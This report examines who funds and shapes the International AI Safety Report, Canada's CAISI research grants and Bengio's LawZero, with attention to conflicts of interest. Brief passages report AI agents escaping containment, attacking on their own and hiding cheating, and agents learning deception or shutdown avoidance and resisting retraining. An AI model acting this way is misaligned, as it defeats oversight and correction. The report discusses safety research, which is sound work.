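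Even a full list of funders would not prove that donors influenced the Report. Proving that would require knowing who drafted which passage and what changed in review. If donors do affect the Report, they probably do so through the supply of specialists. Private donors funded much of the early work on AI safety, so many of the full-time AI risk researchers Bengio can choose from will have built their careers on donors' grants. They may be the best people for the job and still share some of the donors' assumptions.

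The IPCC deals with this problem partly through a detailed policy on conflicts of interest, which Bommasani cites as one source of the panel's credibility. The contributor list in the 2026 edition of the AI report gives affiliations but no other information about possible conflicts of interest.

### Criticisms and replies

Pouget and colleagues published the fullest outside criticism of the Report three months after the interim version, though some of them also worked on the Report at some point. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had helped to write the interim version, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment joined the writing group for 2026. Claire Dennis, one of the critique's lead authors, is probably the Claire Dennis who was in the Secretariat in January 2025.

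They objected that the Report covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out systems such as facial recognition that already affect many people. They also objected that it covered only the risks, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits. Bengio replied in the 2025 edition that people can enjoy the benefits fully only if someone manages the risks, and that he never meant to assess every effect of AI on society. This is a reasonable defence of a specialist review, but it is less convincing if the aim is a picture of AI that the whole world shares. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential too.

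Another complaint was that Britain alone had set the procedures and had given the Chair full editorial control, in a process that involved mostly rich countries. Pouget and colleagues nevertheless praised the diversity of the interim report's writers. The writers of the 2026 edition are less diverse. Of the 33 people in the table who list an employer, only Ng works for one based outside Europe and North America. The Senior Advisers include researchers in Brazil, Chile and China, and the Panel includes nominees of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but both groups advise on the text rather than write it.

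Bengio excluded input from company representatives from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and the writers marked references from AI companies with an asterisk. The exclusion was not quite complete, since Japan's nominee on the Panel worked for Sony. In that report, he also invited companies to submit evidence for the full edition, because they drive most advances in AI and do much of the research on its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the full edition, and 18 reviewed the next.

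A useful review of frontier AI would be hard to write without the companies that build it, and Pouget and colleagues wanted the Report to draw on more private data. The writers can reject what a company tells them, and civil society reviewers outnumber the companies, with 30 organisations on the 2026 list. But readers cannot see which comments the writers accepted. The 2026 edition also names dozens of informal reviewers, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, without listing their employers. Five of the civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ people who helped write the edition.

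Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, as Bengio's late note on o3 in the first full edition showed. To save time, the founding procedures allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, the writers judge a source's quality by its originality, impact and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This leaves more to their judgement than a peer-review rule would, so the choice of writers matters more. The team also introduced Key Updates to keep up with new evidence, and presented the first as a bridge to the 2026 edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The updates help with fast-moving subjects, but each covers only some of the Report's topics.

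The last criticism is that the Report gives too much weight to speculative harms, above all to people losing control of AI. Going by the tables of contents, loss of control took up about ten of the 87 pages on individual risks in January 2025 and about eight of 51 in February 2026. Its share rose from 11 to 16 percent because the later edition dropped other subjects. Bengio's own campaigning may add to the suspicion that he favours the topic. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and had to act now (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio chairs the Report, but its policy neutrality doesn't bind him when he speaks for himself.

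Bengio's team replies that the report describes the uncertainty. Privitera and colleagues wrote in the interim report that experts disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were and when they might happen. For the 2026 edition, Bengio added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, so that readers could see a range of outcomes. He also included well-known sceptics of exaggerated claims about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, a writer of both full editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser.

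Later events have answered part of the criticism. In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues highlighted new evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI to help with cyberattacks. In September, Bengio told the Security Council that in recent months companies' AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and changed their answers to hide that they had cheated.

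## How the Canadian AI Safety Institute turns federal money into research grants

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects, worth about C$4.1 million in total, under the CAISI Research Program, which took its first priorities from the Report. Bengio leads one of the projects. The grants give some idea of how much public money has gone into the field since he took on his official role, and how much of it has gone to him and Mila.

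### From the budget to the laboratory

The federal government announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024, seven months before it launched CAISI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament, gives the funding period as five years. A dedicated office in the department coordinates policy and works with safety institutes abroad, but most of the research happens outside that office.

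C$27 million of the money, or 54 percent, goes to CIFAR under a contribution agreement, a contract that sets conditions on federal money and requires the recipient to account for it. The remaining C$23 million must cover both the office and the work done by the National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research agency. Neither the briefing nor the founding announcement breaks down that sum.

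By late 2025 the NRC had 13 projects under way, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the testing of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). CAISI has also tested models jointly with other countries' institutes, contributing tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and has signed an agreement on safety research with Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. CAISI has published little under its own name. The first blog post on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page dates from July 2026, some 20 months after the launch, and discusses what people who test AI should disclose.

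Ministers can also give CAISI urgent work. In February 2026, a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after exchanging disturbing messages with ChatGPT that OpenAI had not reported to the police. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, asked CAISI to examine OpenAI's safety protocols (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026, *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*). CAISI funds research and informs policy but has no regulatory authority (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*), so it could not order OpenAI to change anything.

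CIFAR distributes its share to laboratories through competitions. It publishes a call, researchers submit proposals through an online portal, and the winners use most of the money to hire people. In the smallest grants, money from the 2024 budget usually goes toward the salary of a postdoctoral researcher, a scientist who recently finished a doctorate and works in a professor's group for a few years.

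### Who chooses the projects

The government calls this stream "investigator-led", meaning that researchers propose their own projects within themes that CIFAR sets. Co-directors Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis provide scientific leadership. Papernot works on computer security and privacy at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila. A Research Council advises CIFAR on how to run the programme. According to CIFAR, the Council meets monthly by video call, and its members receive a small annual honorarium.

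In February 2025 CIFAR named nine Council members in addition to the co-directors. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists two each from Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute, and one each from the NRC, CIFAR and the University of British Columbia. Including the co-directors, eight of the 11 people worked at one of the three national institutes, whose researchers are also the most likely applicants. Benjamin Prud'homme, a member from Mila, was also involved with the Report.

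Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the Vector Institute, joined the Council in February and won one of the programme's first ten grants in June. CIFAR did not explain in its announcement of the grants how it reviewed the applications, so it is unclear whether the Council discussed individual proposals or whether McIlraith stepped aside. None of the other ten people on the Council, including both co-directors, is an investigator on any of the 24 projects. Canada has a limited number of AI safety experts, and a Council made up entirely of people who would never apply might not know the subject well enough to advise on it. Even so, publishing a conflict-of-interest procedure would take little effort.

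Bengio does not sit on the Council, but he has other close ties to the programme. He holds a CIFAR chair and heads the advisory committee of CIFAR's Learning in Machines & Brains programme. In March 2025, while CIFAR was considering the first applications, the government put him in charge of a new group that advises both ministers and CAISI on safety (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*). He had some influence on the agenda through the Report, and then received a grant under that agenda. There is no sign that he took part in the decision on his own application, and the grant was small for someone of his standing.

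### The Report as a starting point

CIFAR opened its first competition on 30 January 2025, the day after the first full edition of the Report came out. Papernot said the programme would try to answer some of the questions in the Report. According to *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025), the call covered how to identify AI-generated content, how to protect privacy in areas such as health care, and what happens when developers train language models on text generated by other models. Papernot told Lowey that nobody yet understood the effects of training on such text. Repeated training on synthetic data might make models unstable when attacked, or make them represent the real world less accurately.

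The January 2025 edition of the Report covered AI's effects on the environment, but the co-directors decided not to fund research on subjects such as energy use, because they wanted to make the best use of limited money and stay focused on safety. They also chose to begin with known and emerging risks, including deepfakes, misinformation, bias and breaches of privacy, rather than Bengio's greatest worry, that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival.

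A year later, the programme's priorities had diverged further from the Report's. In March 2026, a month after Bengio's team had dropped privacy and bias from the Report, CIFAR announced a round of grants for research in the social sciences and humanities. CIFAR probably designed that competition before the new edition came out, so the divergence may not have been deliberate. But the founding announcement described the Report only as an "initial" roadmap, and the co-directors seem to have treated it as one. Bengio's mandate gave him a say in the programme's initial direction but no lasting control.

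### Ten grants of C$100,000

CIFAR planned to support up to six projects in the first competition but supported ten. Each Catalyst Grant, intended for early and risky ideas, was worth C$100,000 for one year. Brooks (2025) writes in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each grant would support up to two postdoctoral researchers. A professor who hires two has C$50,000 for each and nothing left for equipment, travel or computing time. The grants therefore work best for professors who already have a laboratory and other funding.

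Holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs led nine of the ten winning projects, and the tenth had a chairholder on its team. In its first year, the programme mostly paid established AI researchers to take on a safety question. This was a quick way to build up a field, since they could start at once. All ten projects had an investigator from at least one of the three institutes, so the programme did less for people outside them.

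Bengio's project aims to explain what a language model is doing when it produces an answer. A model can give a fluent reason for its answer that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Bengio proposed to train a system to suggest several possible hidden explanations and estimate how good each one is. He uses generative flow networks, a method he helped to develop. Most training methods push a system towards the single answer with the highest score, whereas a generative flow network learns to produce answers in proportion to their scores. If one explanation scores twice as high as another, the network should propose it twice as often. This is helpful when the evidence fits more than one explanation and a confident wrong guess could be dangerous.

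The project eventually aims to build a guardrail, a separate system that monitors an AI agent and could help prevent harmful actions. LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio was launching at the time, has a very similar aim, so this small federal grant at Mila supported the same line of research.

The new C$100,000 grant is almost exactly what Bengio's five-year NSERC grant pays each year, and less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy gave his group annually from 2017. It therefore added a project to his laboratory without making him noticeably more dependent on the government, which already paid for his chair.

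The other nine projects show how broadly CIFAR interpreted safety. Gauthier Gidel at Mila is adapting attacks first developed to fool image-recognition systems, so that developers can automatically search language models for weaknesses. Alán Aspuru-Guzik in Toronto is designing safety equipment for AI-run chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. McIlraith is trying to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that an AI agent has to follow and a person can read. Matthew Taylor of Amii and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI with human experts in a tool that civil society groups can use to detect foreign interference.

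### Larger awards for two teams

In November 2025 CIFAR announced two Solution Networks, teams that receive C$700,000 each over two years to build something people can use. One is developing a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence and legal documents with invented content. In *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025), Maura Grossman, who co-directs the team, said that whether a video is real could determine whether somebody goes to jail. The team wants the tool to detect when its results are uncertain, because many users will be representing themselves in court and can't afford an expert to check those results.

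The other team is studying how language models treat Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Models trained on standard English often mistake Pidgin for offensive language, so a moderation system may remove a harmless post or penalise its author. Researchers in Canada and Nigeria are making the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, and a network of Nigerian citizens will help evaluate the data and the models. The International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in poorer countries, pays part of the cost, so the programme's own contribution to the two networks is somewhat below C$1.4 million. CIFAR did not say how the cost was split.

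The Catalyst Grants and the networks total C$2.4 million for 2025. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) says the programme "deployed" this amount, but it is the full value of the 12 awards, and the networks will be spending their money until late 2027. The total is about 9 percent of CIFAR's C$27 million. If CIFAR has five years to spend its share, as CAISI does, an even pace would be C$5.4 million a year, more than twice the 2025 total.

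A slow start is understandable because CIFAR had to appoint the co-directors and a Council before it could open a competition. It also has to pay for staff, meetings and training out of the C$27 million or find the money elsewhere. The total may also leave out work at the institutes. In the same review, Davidson highlights two projects that are not among the 12: Mila's AI Safety Studio, which works on protecting vulnerable people who use companion chatbots, and a Vector Institute study of 11 leading AI models. At Amii, Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, describes a new five-person team that works alongside the programme. If CIFAR pays for any of this, the institutes receive more than the listed grants, but none of them has published an amount.

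### A partnership with Britain

In July 2025 Canada joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI. It supports research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR and put the coalition's total investment at C$29 million. The other backers include Amazon's cloud computing business, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and a British state research agency. Researchers can apply for grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing time and, for commercial ideas, venture capital.

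Bengio sits on the advisory board with three other computer scientists, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. The Canadian coverage highlighted his membership. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, for example, mentioned it directly under the headline.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR chose four projects at Canadian universities in February 2026 as its part of the Alignment Project. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, less than a tenth of the largest Alignment Project grant, as well as computing time and expert support. At least most of the $1M seems to have stayed in Canada.

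CIFAR may extend the four grants for a second year. The first year costs C$660,000, which leaves C$340,000 of the C$1 million, enough to extend two projects at the same rate. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR and its partners will have to either find more money or let some projects end after a year. Canada's wider partnership with Britain on AI security looks secure for now. Solomon renewed it during a visit to London on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

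These four projects are more theoretical than most of the earlier ones. Bei Jiang at Amii studies failures so rare that normal testing would miss them. A tester who tried a model at random would need about three million attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a million uses. Statisticians have more efficient methods for such problems, which Jiang wants to apply to language models. Linglong Kong, also at Amii, is investigating whether developers can reliably correct a model that resists retraining. Zhijing Jin at the Vector Institute uses game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, generates data from simulated particle physics, where the right answers are known, to test theories of how neural networks learn.

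### Mila's share of the grants

CIFAR announced a second round of eight Catalyst projects in March 2026, worth just over C$1 million in total. The table lists all four rounds and where each project's first-named investigator works, according to CIFAR's announcements. The C$125,000 figure for the last round is an average because CIFAR did not publish the individual amounts.

| Round | Projects | Value of each | Total | Led from Mila | Led from Amii | Led from Vector | Led from elsewhere |
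|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | C$1 million | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | C$1.4 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | C$0.66 million | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Catalyst projects, March 2026 | 8 | about C$125,000 | C$1 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **24** | | **C$4.06 million** | **5** | **4** | **5** | **10** |

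Researchers at Mila, Bengio's institute, led four projects in the first round and took part in a fifth, but they have led only one of the 14 projects since. Mila's five projects account for about C$525,000, or 13 percent of the money. The Vector Institute's share is 29 percent, mostly because of the network on Nigerian Pidgin, and someone from Vector also co-directs the network on court evidence. These shares are rough, since several teams span two or three institutions and will divide their grants among them, but Mila has clearly not received most of the money.

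Mila has received far more money through Bengio's British appointment than through the Canadian programme, which used his Report as a guide. DSIT's £720,000 contract for the Report's 2025/26 edition was worth about C$1.3 million at the exchange rate in the Canadian government's announcement, or about two and a half times the value of the five grants. This comparison slightly overstates Mila's gain, because much of the contract was for writers and designers who may not work there.

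In the latest round, seven of the eight lead investigators are from outside the three institutes, a big change from June 2025. The change is probably due to the round's subject. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes work by political scientists, economists, psychologists and specialists in Indigenous governance, few of whom belong to institutes built around machine learning.

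Semra Sevi and Can Mekik in Toronto, for example, will survey a representative sample of voters several times to find out whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change political views more than a single conversation does. They will also distinguish between two possible causes: the relationship a person builds with the chatbot and the chatbot's ability to tailor its arguments to information it already has. Michael Inzlicht, also in Toronto, will run large experiments on whether a chatbot that seems to care leads people to make worse medical decisions. The only team led from Mila studies how AI can correct false beliefs in English and French. It includes researchers from FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, so this project too combines public and private research.

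### The research chairs

The CAISI grants are small compared with the funding for the chairs that many of their recipients already hold. The chairs are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there, and each comes with five years of funding (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). When the government renewed its wider AI strategy in 2021, it included C$162.2 million over ten years for academic talent, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*.

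In the latest round of appointments, in May 2026, the government and CIFAR put C$24 million into 42 new and renewed chairs (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI talent*). That averages C$571,000 per researcher, or about C$114,000 a year over five years. A chair therefore pays slightly more per year than a Catalyst Grant and lasts five times as long. Amii, in Edmonton, has 32 of the 42 chairs (CTV News, 2026, *Feds pledge $24M to further increase Canadian AI research*).

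The chairs give researchers secure funding to work on subjects they choose, including safety. Both co-directors of the safety programme hold one. Others work on subjects such as drug discovery, robotics and insect monitoring. CIFAR lists some chair holders with companies as well as universities, including Roger Grosse with Anthropic and Joelle Pineau with Cohere. Five years of flexible funding is probably more useful to an academic who wants to speak freely about AI than a one-year grant for a specified project.

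Funding for the chairs has not been entirely secure either. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for C$434 million, including C$186 million to extend the chairs until 2036. They warned that Canada would have no means of recruiting more AI researchers after March 2026, while technology companies and foreign universities were making large offers. The government did not include the request in its November 2025 budget. The awards of May 2026 brought the number of chairs to 143 and were the last before the government updated the strategy (Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*).

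### The 2026 strategy

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada on 4 June 2026, the government promised C$50 million "to expand the capabilities" of CAISI. The money is for tracking emerging risks, technical research and open evaluations of AI models.

This is the same amount as CAISI's founding budget, but it is probably new money, which would bring CAISI's total commitment to C$100 million. In the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on its earlier AI spending, the first C$50 million is for creating CAISI, while the strategy is meant to enlarge the existing institute. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a reprint of a Globe and Mail article, describes the strategy as new spending, and Hemmadi and Osman call the money for safety research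 a "small boost".

In the strategy, the government set no timetable for the new C$50 million and did not say how it would be divided between CIFAR, the NRC and CAISI's office. Tracking risks and evaluating models sound more like work for the office and the NRC than for professors. On the day of the announcement, CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, welcomed the plan for more chairs but mentioned the safety programme only as existing work (CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026)). If CIFAR had secured a large part of the new money, he would presumably have said so. For now, university researchers can count on only the C$27 million.

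The strategy was more generous to academic AI research in general. The government plans to raise the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, a net increase of up to 57. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 70 more appointments. Both figures could be right if some of the new chairs replace people who leave. At the average value of the May awards, 70 chairs would cost about C$40 million over five years. The three institutes will also share C$130 million to turn research into businesses, almost five times what the government has given CIFAR for safety research. They had requested C$108 million for commercial programmes.

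### Too small, and aimed at the wrong risks?

The most common criticism of the CAISI Research Program is that its budget is tiny compared with the industry it studies. Lowey compared its C$27 million with Amazon's capital spending, which the company expected to average about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, most of it on AI. At that rate, Amazon spends the equivalent of the program's whole budget in less than two hours. Régis agreed that the gap "is certainly a challenge" with no easy solution, but argued that it would only widen if governments stopped paying for independent research.

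The programme is also small beside private donors to AI safety, who are a fairer comparison than Amazon because finding faults in a model does not require building data centres. The C$2.4 million that CIFAR awarded in 2025 is roughly US$1.7 million, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving committed that year to technical safety, security and training. Canada's programme can start new projects and train young researchers, but it is not yet a realistic alternative to private funding for safety researchers on any significant scale.

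Computing power is a related problem. Papernot said that the C$2 billion the government had set aside for computing in 2024 was "really just keeping us afloat", because academics need so much of it to study large models. One answer he suggested is to make developers pay for more of the testing. In principle, a company could use cryptography to prove that its model has a certain property, and an outsider could check the proof using little computing power, without repeating the company's work. But somebody would have to require companies to provide such proofs, and CAISI cannot. Canada's proposed AI law might have led to rules of this kind, but it died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

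The 2026 strategy also drew criticism for its lack of rules. Helen Hayes, a fellow at Simon Fraser University, objected that the government was treating public distrust of AI as an education problem. She said that teaching young people how AI works does nothing to establish whether the systems were designed responsibly or tested for harm. CAISI's extra C$50 million pays for some testing, but it is only about 2 percent of the strategy's C$2.3 billion.

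The decision to begin with present and emerging risks is harder to judge, though it has obvious advantages for a public programme. Taxpayers can see the value of a tool that detects fake evidence, and researchers can check within two years whether it works. Régis and Papernot also argued that safety goes together with wider use of AI, since people won't adopt technology they don't trust. That argument suits a government whose main aim is adoption, and it favours research on harms that Canadians already encounter in daily life.

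People who share Bengio's concerns could reply that other parts of government and many companies already have reasons to deal with these risks. A loss of control over advanced AI has no victims yet, so there is less pressure to fund research on it. CIFAR's stated remit does include long-term as well as short-term risks, and seven of the 24 projects are mainly about keeping AI agents under control or aligned with human values, if one counts those of Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and McIlraith and the four in the Alignment Project. These seven received C$960,000, just under a quarter of the total. A wider definition would add a few more, such as Aspuru-Guzik's work on automated laboratories.

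The two networks on court evidence and Nigerian Pidgin received nearly 50% more than those seven projects combined. The choice is defensible, because private donors already spend heavily on the most extreme risks and few would pay for a study of Pidgin. But it also means Canadian academics who want to work mainly on loss of control will still seek most of their funding from those donors.

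## LawZero: from private donations to Canadian and German public money

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal focused on the risk of losing control of AI, with about US$30 million from philanthropists. The same month, CIFAR awarded him C$100,000 for similar work at Mila. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, which would make governments by far its largest funders.

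### The first donors

VCBacked's *LawZero* (2025), an entry in a commercial database, lists Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Gates Foundation as LawZero's top investors. They are donors, since a non-profit has no shares to sell. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has long funded research on threats to humanity's survival and has close links to effective altruism. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is a more conventional science philanthropist, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences also supports the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also backed the launch.

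Donors linked to effective altruism therefore helped to start LawZero, though it is unclear how much each gave. Bengio depended on them more than he had at Mila, which the Canadian government already funded generously when Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant added safety research there. He could have carried on without that grant. Donors paid for all of LawZero, and if they had withdrawn, he would have kept his professorship but probably lost most of the staff.

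The Gates Foundation joined LawZero's donors on 25 August 2025, with a grant for safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). LawZero did not disclose the amount, but Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero's total funding had risen from US$30 million at the launch to more than US$35 million. The grant was probably about US$5 million, unless other donors also gave money that summer.

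On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, the American chip maker, without stating its value. LawZero needs computing power at least as much as cash, so the gift could help it a lot. NVIDIA's biggest customers include the companies whose AI agents LawZero wants to monitor. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA asked for anything in return, but it has a more direct interest in how fast the industry grows than most of Bengio's earlier philanthropic funders did.

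### An AI without goals

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. Most AI companies are building agents, which choose actions to reach a goal, and an agent may learn that deceiving people or avoiding shutdown helps it reach that goal. Bengio wants a system without a goal, which would look for hypotheses that explain its data and use them to predict what is likely to be true or to happen. In Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable essay from November 2026, Barry explains how such a system could act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if that probability exceeded a set threshold. Bengio also hopes that scientists will use the system directly, for example to discover drugs.

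### From a letter of intent to C$300 million

Ottawa's support became public on 19 February 2026, when Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said at an event alongside the AI summit in New Delhi that the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). A letter of intent normally records a plan without obliging anyone to pay. Solomon did not say how much the government would give, and LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total.

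*Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, The Gentle Light's summary of a Globe and Mail article, cites an unnamed source who put the amount under discussion at more than C$100 million. LawZero had about 30 employees at the time and planned to grow to over 200. It wanted most of the money for computing power and hiring researchers.

Germany's interest also dates from that month. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a declaration in which the two countries named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. Their new alliance was meant to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology, so LawZero had become part of industrial and foreign policy as well as safety policy.

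Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, announced the funding on 16 September 2026 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. Riehl (2026) wrote in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) called the sum "up to" C$300 million, so it may receive less.

*Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which add up to C$300 million if a euro is worth C$1.50. *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, uses the same equivalence when it describes Germany's €100 million as half of the total. If Germany has fixed its share in euros, the Canadian-dollar total will change with the exchange rate.

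The table lists the funding by date and converts US dollars at about C$1.33, the rate implied by Be Giant's figure of C$40 million for the launch donations.

| Date | Backer | Sum announced | In Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Private donors | about US$30 million | C$40 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | not disclosed | perhaps C$7 million |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | computing, value not disclosed | unknown |
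| September 2026 | Canada | up to C$150 million | up to C$150 million |
| September 2026 | Germany | up to €100 million | up to C$150 million |

If both governments pay in full, they will contribute more than six times what LawZero had raised from private donors by August 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, the Canadian half alone exceeds the C$125 million that the 2017 federal budget gave the entire national AI strategy. It is also three times the new money the government promised CAISI in June 2026.

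### What the two governments are paying for

The German money has the clearest condition. The digital ministry in Berlin says it will support research and development at LawZero's new German site. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, but it must find premises and recruit a team before it can spend close to €100 million. It may therefore spend the German half more slowly than the Canadian half, and it probably can't move German money to Montréal whenever a project there runs short.

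In Canada, LawZero will set up its own computing infrastructure, which it says it needs to do its research at scale, with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data centre companies. According to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, only part of LawZero's infrastructure will be in Canada. The rest could be in Germany or wherever NVIDIA provides its donated computing. Much of the Canadian funding could thus go to data centre companies rather than to scientists' salaries, which suits a government that wants AI infrastructure in Canada.

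The payment timetable is less clear. With a ceiling of this kind, the funder usually reimburses costs as they arise or pays in instalments as the recipient reaches agreed milestones. Either method would let the governments stop if the research failed. The governments could instead have agreed to pay most of the money early, because data centre companies want long contracts. The period the money covers matters a great deal to LawZero. A team of 200 that cost C$200,000 a person would need C$40 million a year before paying for any computing, so C$300 million might last five years with a modest computing budget and much less with a large one.

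Ownership of the results could cause disagreement later. LawZero wants AI to be a global public good. Solomon said the investment would help build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms", and Wildberger presented it as an alternative to autonomous agents that people might not be able to control. These aims are compatible as long as LawZero publishes its work, but would conflict if the system succeeded and one government wanted its own companies to have it first, since a guardrail protects the most people when every developer can use it, including American and Chinese ones.

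It is also hard to tell which budgets the money comes from. The Canadian half could be part of the C$2.3 billion in the June 2026 strategy or additional to it. Menhard's *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* (2026) shows that outsiders struggle to trace any of the German federal government's AI spending. Only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section of the main budget mention AI in their titles, and the ministry did not answer Menhard's questions about how the spending breaks down.

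Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, found items worth just over €800 million with a clear link to AI in Germany's main budget for 2026. The digital ministry had 14 percent of that, or about €112 million. Paying LawZero's €100 million in a single year would use up nearly all of the ministry's share, so Germany will probably spread the payments over several years or take them from its special fund for infrastructure. The digital ministry expects €3.75 billion of its €5.3 billion for 2027 to come from that fund. Parliament was still negotiating the 2027 budget in mid-November, two months after Wildberger made the promise in Montréal.

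### The board and conflicts of interest

Valérie Pisano sits on LawZero's board and is also president and chief executive of Mila, the institute where Bengio developed LawZero before its launch. Mila remains LawZero's operating partner, and many LawZero researchers have connections there. This saved LawZero from building an administration from nothing, but it gives Pisano competing interests in any agreement between the two organisations, including over the price of whatever Mila provides.

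The overlap became more significant the day after the announcement. McLauchlan (2026), in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*, reports that Solomon had given Mila the job of advancing open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). He put the federal backing at "tens of millions" of dollars, and Pisano confirmed that she was still negotiating. In the same week, one minister announced C$150 million for LawZero and discussed a further large sum with Pisano, a LawZero director who was negotiating for Mila, which Bengio also founded.

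Canadian law requires directors of federally incorporated non-profits to disclose an interest in a significant contract and normally not to vote on it. If LawZero follows that practice, Pisano would leave decisions about Mila to the other directors. Publishing the contracts between LawZero and Mila, including their value, would let taxpayers check that public money given for one purpose was not supporting the other organisation.

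Bengio's own position is more delicate, because he leads the group that advises Canadian ministers on AI safety, and their government now funds his laboratory. He may have had no part in discussions about LawZero's funding, and ministers could have learned about his research from his public work. Still, if he tells a minister that loss of control is an urgent danger, he has an interest in the response, because his laboratory offers a solution and needs money to build it. He held his views on the danger well before LawZero existed, but his advice on what to do about it deserves a second opinion from someone with no stake in the decision.

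The same applies to the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and his writers assess technical safeguards. While they were preparing the 2026 edition, LawZero had only private money and a small team. If he chairs a third edition, he will be judging the field while running one of its largest publicly funded laboratories, and readers will need more than a list of contributors' employers to understand that.

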